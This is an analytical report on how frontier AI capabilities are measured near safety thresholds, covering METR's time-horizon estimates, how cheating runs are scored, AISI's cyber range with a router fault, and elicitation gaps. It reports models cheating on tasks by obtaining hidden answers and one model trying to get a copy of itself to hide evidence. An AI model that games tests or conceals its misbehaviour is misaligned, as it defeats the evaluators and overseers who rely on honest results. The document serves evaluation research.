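METR judged that further development over the next six months carried a low risk, whichever scoring rule it used. Using pessimistic assumptions about how fast OpenAI's models were improving, it projected that the time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable projections also stayed under 20 hours, which METR considered too low for either of the dangers it was assessing.

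Part of its reasoning was that a model with a 20-hour time horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering without close supervision, because checking code in detail often takes people more than a tenth of the time it would take them to write it. METR had also found that AI agents did worse in messy real situations than on tests like its own.

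Other evidence supported the verdict. METR gave the model two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The final version of the model made two attempts at each project, and an earlier version made three at each. All ten attempts failed, as GPT-5's had, although one of the ten made notable progress. Scores that OpenAI shared from other tests showed a mild improvement over GPT-5. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

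But the choice of scoring rule matters more to this argument than METR's report suggests. The projection of 13 hours 25 minutes started from the lowest of the four figures in the table. With the same growth rate, dropping the seven tasks raises the projection to about 17 hours, and also counting the cheating runs as successes raises it to about 26 hours, which is past METR's 20-hour bound.

The low-risk verdict was still reasonable. METR had good grounds for counting runs as failures when the model had unambiguously cheated, and it never said that danger begins at a time horizon of 20 hours. But under the most generous scoring, the verdict would have depended mainly on the argument about how agents perform in real situations, because the time horizon would have supported it much less.

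### When the scoring rule decides the result

Seven months later, in June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a revised version of its suite and could not get a usable time horizon. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model tested on the same scaffold. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the suite gives reliable measurements. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (nearly six years of full-time work). Changing from the strictest treatment of cheating to the most lenient multiplied Sol's time horizon by more than 20, whereas it had multiplied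 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by about 1.4.

Discarding cheating runs avoids treating them as evidence either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol's limits. To estimate the time horizon, METR had to extend the curve beyond the tasks for which it had honest results, which means that small differences on short tasks have enormous effects on the estimate.

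Suppose that a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and that the longest tasks with usable results take four hours. The curve gives the following time horizons, depending on how the model does on the four-hour tasks:

| Success rate on four-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 75% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 43 hours |
| 85% | about 720 hours |

With 20 four-hour tasks, the top and bottom rows differ by two successes, which chance alone could easily produce. A few results from runs without cheating on tasks of 20 or 50 hours would rule out most of these possibilities, but an evaluator who discards cheating runs will lack those results if the model cheats on its hardest tasks.

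Counting the cheating runs as failures keeps the long tasks in the calculation and so narrows the interval, but part of that precision is false. A model that cheated on a 20-hour task may have been able to do the work and cheated because that was quicker. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour estimate may depend partly on how clearly METR had forbidden shortcuts. As in the example with 20 tasks, the answer lies between the results of the strict and lenient rules, but here those results are so far apart that the suite cannot rule anything out.

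METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

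This is weaker support than METR had in November. The other test results came from the company whose model was under review. The long-term trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, whereas one purpose of testing a particular model is to find out whether it has jumped ahead of the trend. The conclusion is still plausible, mostly because the Critical threshold is so demanding. The same evidence would be much less convincing for a model that seemed close to it. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve both of METR's reports before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and made no changes to its conclusions.)

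All three scoring rules also depend on the evaluator noticing the cheating, because an undetected cheating run counts as an honest success under each. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, but warned that a later model might appear to behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

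### A flaw that helped the model

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) kept and published a result from a test with a known fault. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its builders did not plant a way in. The models had to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network without human help.

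*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

However, AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems directly when they should have had to break into the company's outer machines first. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists this among several limits that AISI acknowledged. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly on simulated machines.

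METR would count exploiting a bug in the test environment as cheating, and the two Astra models benefited from one. Whether that should count against them depends on what the test measures. An evaluator learns little about a model's ability to write software if the model finds a way around the exercise. But a hacking test is meant to measure whether a model can find and use weaknesses in a network, and real companies also misconfigure their routers. The fault made this network easier than AISI intended, but the models still had to break into the internal systems. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

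If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the head start alone was not enough to solve the range. The fault makes the Astra models' successes weaker evidence of capability, because the router may account for part of each one. But Sol failed even though the network was easier than intended, so its failures are stronger evidence of limited capability. An evaluator who discarded every result from the faulty network would lose the evidence from both the successes and the failures.

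The fault does matter for one part of OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cyber attack if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second criterion, and the router let the models skip a stage near the start. AISI still said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical using other evidence at its launch in November, three months earlier, so no safeguard depended on Zero Energy alone.

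Discarding GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run does little harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the model's success rate would have been 92% instead of 100%. Leaving it out is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with how well the model was doing, whereas Sol's cheating on METR's suite may well have depended on how hard each task was. Infrastructure failures can still bias the result, since hard attempts tend to run longer and so have more time to hit one, but with a single lost run out of 12 this makes almost no difference.

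GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence about its ability against this particular network. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 74%. But all 12 runs were attempts at the same task, so they don't measure how often the model would succeed against other networks. Unlike the networks of most real organisations, AISI's was small and had no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment.

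## New suites and suites with few hard tasks

Evaluators find many of a suite's faults only by using it, so a new suite usually has more faults than an old one. A suite is immature if few people have attempted its tasks, if its builders guessed the difficulty of some tasks instead of measuring it, if nobody has checked its graders against a range of real solutions, or if too few models have taken it for anyone to know what a given score means.

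Even a suite in regular use can take a long time to mature. METR introduced its time-horizon method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. In January 2026, after ten months of use, it removed 15 of those tasks and changed 53 others, together 40% of the original set. Most of these revisions were made because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. Thirteen of the changes affected only the figure for how long a person needs to complete the task.

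### Why hard tasks are scarce

The hardest tasks matter most near a threshold, because once a model passes everything easier, only they can show that its ability has a limit. They are usually also the newest tasks in a suite, because test developers aim slightly beyond what current models can do. METR, for example, mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years.

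Cost limits the number of hard tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two timed human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. People also fail at hard tasks more often, and METR gets no completion time from a failed attempt. Its revised suite has 31 tasks that it estimates would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only five of them.

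If no model has solved a task, the evaluator can't tell from the failures alone whether the task is very hard or is impossible because of a fault.

These shortages recur at higher levels of difficulty as the best models improve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's result by training it on similar work, perhaps unintentionally.

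### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four attempts per task, but that it had no valid human time for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

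The model then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits the curve from the previous section, in which h is the time horizon and b sets the steepness. A computer searches for the values of h and b that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. Some tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as four. The fitted curve also gives time horizons at other success rates:

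time horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 50%, the term in brackets equals 1, so the time horizon is h. At 80%, the term equals 1/4, so if b is 0.8, the time horizon is a little under a fifth of h.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. METR therefore needs extra tasks more than extra runs, as with the Cybench results.

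METR calculates its confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random samples of its data. For each sample, it draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from those families, and runs of those tasks, in the same way, fits a new curve and records the time horizon. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded values.

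Suppose a suite had only five long tasks, and a model attempted each once and passed three. In about one in eleven random draws, the model would pass at most one of the five. In about one in thirteen, it would pass all five, and the fitted time horizon could then be enormous because there would be no failures on long tasks to lower the curve.

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite in late 2025 and estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's intervals had usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, but the suite was close to saturation, and this upper limit was more than four times the estimate. One of the method's main authors wrote "I really have no idea" about whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

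### The same models on a revised suite

METR's January 2026 revision was partly meant to narrow these intervals. It added 73 tasks, bringing the total to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The models had not changed, so the table shows how much an estimate can move for other reasons.

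| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a developer had set a trigger at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the original suite and above it on the revised one. Neither result would have been strong evidence, because three hours was inside GPT-5's confidence interval on both suites.

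METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. This is only limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the new suite kept 155 of the original 170, many of them unaltered. The old and new estimates should therefore have been closer than the intervals suggest.

METR had also changed the software that runs its tests. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when the software changed, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. But when METR ran three models on the revised tasks with both the old and new software, each model's results were almost the same. METR attributes most of the overall change in results to the new tasks and to chance.

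It also thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A three-hour time horizon on the revised suite is therefore not quite equivalent to one on the original. A developer that uses a time horizon as a trigger score has to say which version of the suite it means.

### How the choice of curve changes the answer

When a model is near the limit of what a suite can measure, few results constrain the upper end of its curve, and the estimate depends more on how the evaluator calculates it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines this mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the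 12-hour figure literally.

As with GPT-5.6 Sol, results on short tasks had a large effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon. The model occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the computer settles on a shallow curve, which takes longer to fall to 50%. METR altered the data to give Opus 4.6 a success on every task under 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A later model that stopped making careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore seem less capable than its predecessor. (Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop.)

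METR tried eleven other curves and fitting methods, and the reasonable ones gave 50% time horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used one slope for every model. METR had also found that a mistaken term in its calculation made all the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

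The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are published online with their solutions, so it would be reasonable to leave them out in case a model had seen them in training. Leaving them out changes the time horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of that difference of nearly five hours comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0 and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% on one and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere, so METR thinks the scores are genuine. If they are, leaving them out would discard real evidence of ability, but most of the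 difference would still come from a handful of tasks.

### Errors in the human times

METR's confidence intervals treat the human time for each task as exact, but these times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When someone guesses the length instead, 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four.

Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks in a suite look longer than they are, because a task can rank among the longest either by really being long or by being overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random errors to the human times, measuring how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolating back to a suite with no errors. For Opus 4.6, this gave a time horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half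 of the headline figure and at the bottom of its interval. The correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from nothing to 60%.

Other corrections raise models' time horizons. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the human times with failed attempts included, and models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so the true correction may be smaller. ErnestScribbler also found that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would be multiplied or divided by 2.3. Such an error is plausible because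 METR's contractors are skilled, but engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster.

Even perfectly accurate human completion times might be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty directly from models' results, they found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability was enough to move a model's time horizon from one end of that range to the other. Accounting for this moved some of the time horizons in that range outside METR's 95% intervals. Today's models are far past this range, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks won't include similar ranges of nearly equal difficulty. If a developer placed a safety trigger within such a range, a minor upgrade could set it off.

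Time horizon estimates at higher success rates are even less settled. They matter for thresholds about dependable automation, where succeeding half the time is not enough. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% time horizons, in some cases doubling them. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses the same data but concludes that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high. Its reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the time horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

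The curve is also a weak basis for predictions about tasks longer than any in the suite. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve's shape cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce an identical curve. Several analysts had inferred from the shape that it does. Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence on this question, but on the revised suite the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

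### METR's evaluations after the suite reached its limit

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published time horizons, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few near that length.

METR's next evaluations of Anthropic's models relied less on the time horizon. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR reported that it could not establish a bound without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with the existing trend. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic,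 including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR had access to the model for ten business days. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR called the work preliminary and said the evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

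Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to substitute for the company's researchers, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but five tasks are weak evidence for ruling anything out. Results from such a small test can be consistent with a model slightly above the threshold as well as one below it. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.

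METR was more explicit about its uncertainty in its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based primarily on the training competition and information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

On November 20, METR published results from a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

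The new set also includes open-ended work that a program cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These tasks may reveal limits that the coding tasks no longer can, but grading them depends on human opinion, and nobody yet knows how well they predict whether a model can run a research project. The 27-hour figure also comes from new tasks, which have been used much less than the ones METR spent ten months correcting.

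### A clear trend and an uncertain position

Most of these errors have little effect on METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving. If every human time were twice what it should be, every model's time horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error in one model's result also matters little over a long period. A time horizon has to double 13 times to grow from two seconds to four and a half hours. If the second figure should be nine hours, there were 14 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time is only 7% shorter.

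When ErnestScribbler varied the human task times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though individual time horizons changed far more. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time. For models released since 2023, METR's doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the revised one.

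An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend too. METR has measured so few of its longest tasks that it could be consistently overestimating or underestimating their length, which would make recent progress look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short. He could not test this without more data from METR.

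A developer with a threshold needs to know where one model stands, and the same data are much weaker evidence of that. The original interval for Opus 4.5 covered a factor of 11, or about three and a half doublings, which is 15 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so several models in a row could come out while the evidence remained too weak to show whether any of them had crossed the threshold. METR can often tell that a new model is better than an old one, because both attempt the same tasks, even when it can't tell whether either has passed five hours.

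Even limited data can show that a model is below a threshold if the model is far enough below it. In November 2025, the whole confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was well below METR's 20-hour bound. Three months later, Opus 4.6's estimate was 12 hours, but its interval reached 66 hours, so METR could not have used the interval to rule out a time horizon above 20 hours.

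## When a low score reflects the test and not the model

More hard tasks would narrow METR's intervals, but the results would still depend on the instructions, tools and computing time that METR gave each model. Someone who supplies better instructions and tools, or more computing time, may get better results from the same model. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, even after testers have allowed for chance and faulty tasks.

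Repeating a test does not correct a score that is low because the model had too few tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer ran the 2-million-token test 10,000 times on the same tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.6% to 5.4%. That estimate would be precise, but it would still be only a sixth of the success rate an attacker might get with 50 million tokens.

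### How a test holds a model back

The simplest cause is that the model refuses to answer. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a grader that finds no answer records a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes biology tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In the tests that required long answers or a series of actions, the version of GPT-5 with safeguards refused every prompt. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse, scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of those tests.

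The helpful-only version can score lower than the ordinary one. On SecureBio's quiz about human pathogens, where refusals were rare, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the ordinary version scored 53.7%. A tester who wants to rule out an ability therefore needs to test both. In June 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests for Claude Sonnet 5 on a helpful-only version and several snapshots from training, and reported the highest score on each test.

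Weak prompts and missing tools can lower a score as much as refusals can. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Meta ran hacking tests without letting its model reason step by step or use tools. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta had concluded this from results that could not support it.

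A model may also score low because it stops too early. The small version of GPT-5 broke into one of OpenAI's simulated networks in two of 30 runs without hints, while the full-sized version never broke into any. OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that the larger model's runs were typically shorter. The smaller model's result gave testers more reason to suspect that the larger model's score of zero understated its ability.

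Token budgets can stop a model while it is still working, and a test that allows only one attempt fails a model that would have succeeded on its third. This is why some tests use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Testers also rarely train a model on the dangerous task, although a determined attacker with a copy of the model could. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed after one success in ten tries, because it expected that a model that succeeded even once could "likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate".

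### The RE-Bench discrepancy

In early 2025, Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) at 0.21 on four of METR's RE-Bench research tasks, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. If elicitation explained the whole difference, it raised the older model's score by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 gained by upgrading to the new model.

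But Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes its tasks as a "modified subset" and says that differences in infrastructure prevent direct comparison with METR's scores. A score of 0 matches the solution that the model starts with and 1 matches an expert's, so the scores are not success rates.

The two organisations may also have combined their runs differently. Anthropic reported an average, while METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* gives results for the best of several attempts within a total time budget. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also used a best-of-several scaffold. This choice has a large effect on RE-Bench because most agent solutions score close to 0 and a few are very good. For example, a model that scores 1 on 21% of its runs and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.21, but its expected best score over three runs is 0.51.

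Those invented figures show only that scoring could explain the gap. Similarly, the score on Google DeepMind's only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's, though he accepted that there might be a good reason for the difference. His complaint that Anthropic should have explained it is fair.

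The discrepancy probably would not have changed Anthropic's verdict. A score of 0.51 is still well short of the expert level, and Anthropic had other evidence, including a 23% success rate on 42 hard software problems, where its trigger was 50%. But the discrepancy is some reason to ask whether the 23% was also too low.

### What larger token budgets revealed in 2026

The best measurements of the elicitation gap concern token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than most published tests allow. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. Models could also submit an answer, then revise it or try something else. The table gives the average gain from the larger budget.

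| Suite | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

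The FrontierMath figure is rough because the team used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software suites are small partly because testers already use large budgets there. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within its small usual budget.

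Larger token budgets made the most difference to hacking tests. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its short cyber tasks with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, the estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. Even so, a developer with a trigger anywhere between 2 and 12 hours would find that the best models crossed it only with the larger budget.

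Longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute and millions on an hour-long job, and it would use billions on a week of work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most near a threshold. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

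On software tasks, METR found smaller gains from larger token budgets than AISI did. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, but the model gained only modestly from anything beyond 5 million. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million. AISI's large gains may not apply outside hacking, so a tester has to measure the effect for each domain and each new model.

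A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. An attacker trying to break into a server can see whether each attempt worked, while a novice following laboratory instructions may wait weeks to find out. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain for someone without an answer key, because the team gave credit if any submitted answer was correct.

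### Better-known tools are not always better

Testing a model with a commercial coding agent may not draw out its full ability. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at under an hour on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and at 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's main scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed slightly, but METR expected Codex to do worse in a direct comparison as well. An evaluator who had used only Codex would have reported about a third of the longer time horizon, or less.

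The difference was much smaller for other models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the companies' scaffolds with METR's own on the revised suite. When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, than with METR's in 50.7% of samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in 14.5% of samples.

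Codex and Claude Code are designed for a person to check in now and then, but nobody does so in METR's tests. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run on Codex by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. In one run on Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve both products.

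### Anthropic's 2024 admissions

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers). It believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

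Another listed shortfall was that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the first version of the policy called for. Under this buffer, a model that stayed below the trigger should also stay below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic said its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

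Anthropic then replaced the fixed buffer with a forecast of what better training and prompting might add before the next tests. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing elicitation. Since February 2026 it has published Risk Reports, which assess all its models together. Between reports, it must publish a new analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed.

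Dropping a number that nobody could calculate was sensible, but the new rule also has a weakness. Anthropic uses capability tests to judge whether a model is significantly more capable, so if the tests don't bring out the new model's full abilities, Anthropic may wrongly conclude that no new analysis is necessary. It reduces this risk by looking at trends during training as well as the finished model.

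### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can judge a low score only if they know how the tester obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without those details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared what seven developers had reported about their dangerous-capability tests.

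| Developer | Version without refusals | Repeated attempts | Training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested | 30 on hacking tasks, 5 on long virology tasks | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Tested | 12 on hacking tasks, often 1 on AI research tasks | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported | No tests reported |

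None of the seven reported training a model on the dangerous task. This omission matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can train them further and the developer can't take them back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers of such models should do elicitation testing before release, and that every developer should publish its results as a lower bound, with the test conditions.

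With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI went further than usual by running extra biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a stronger setting it also sold access to, which uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. The model was close to the High threshold in biology, and parallel work could raise its scores. For most other safety tests, OpenAI treated results from the ordinary setting as a good enough guide to the stronger one. The extra tests did not decide the outcome, because OpenAI applied its High safeguards to both settings as a precaution. The approach was still sound, because a few points of under-elicitation matter much more when a model is just below a threshold than when it is far below.

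Readers can also use details like these to reassess an old result. The security company Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns (rounds of action and response) on each of its hacking challenges. The model solved none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. By March 2026 the company, renamed Irregular, was allowing 1,000 turns in joint work with AISI. They found that tests with typical turn limits understated models' ability, although models as old as GPT-5 gained less from the extra turns than newer ones.

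### Models that recognise a test

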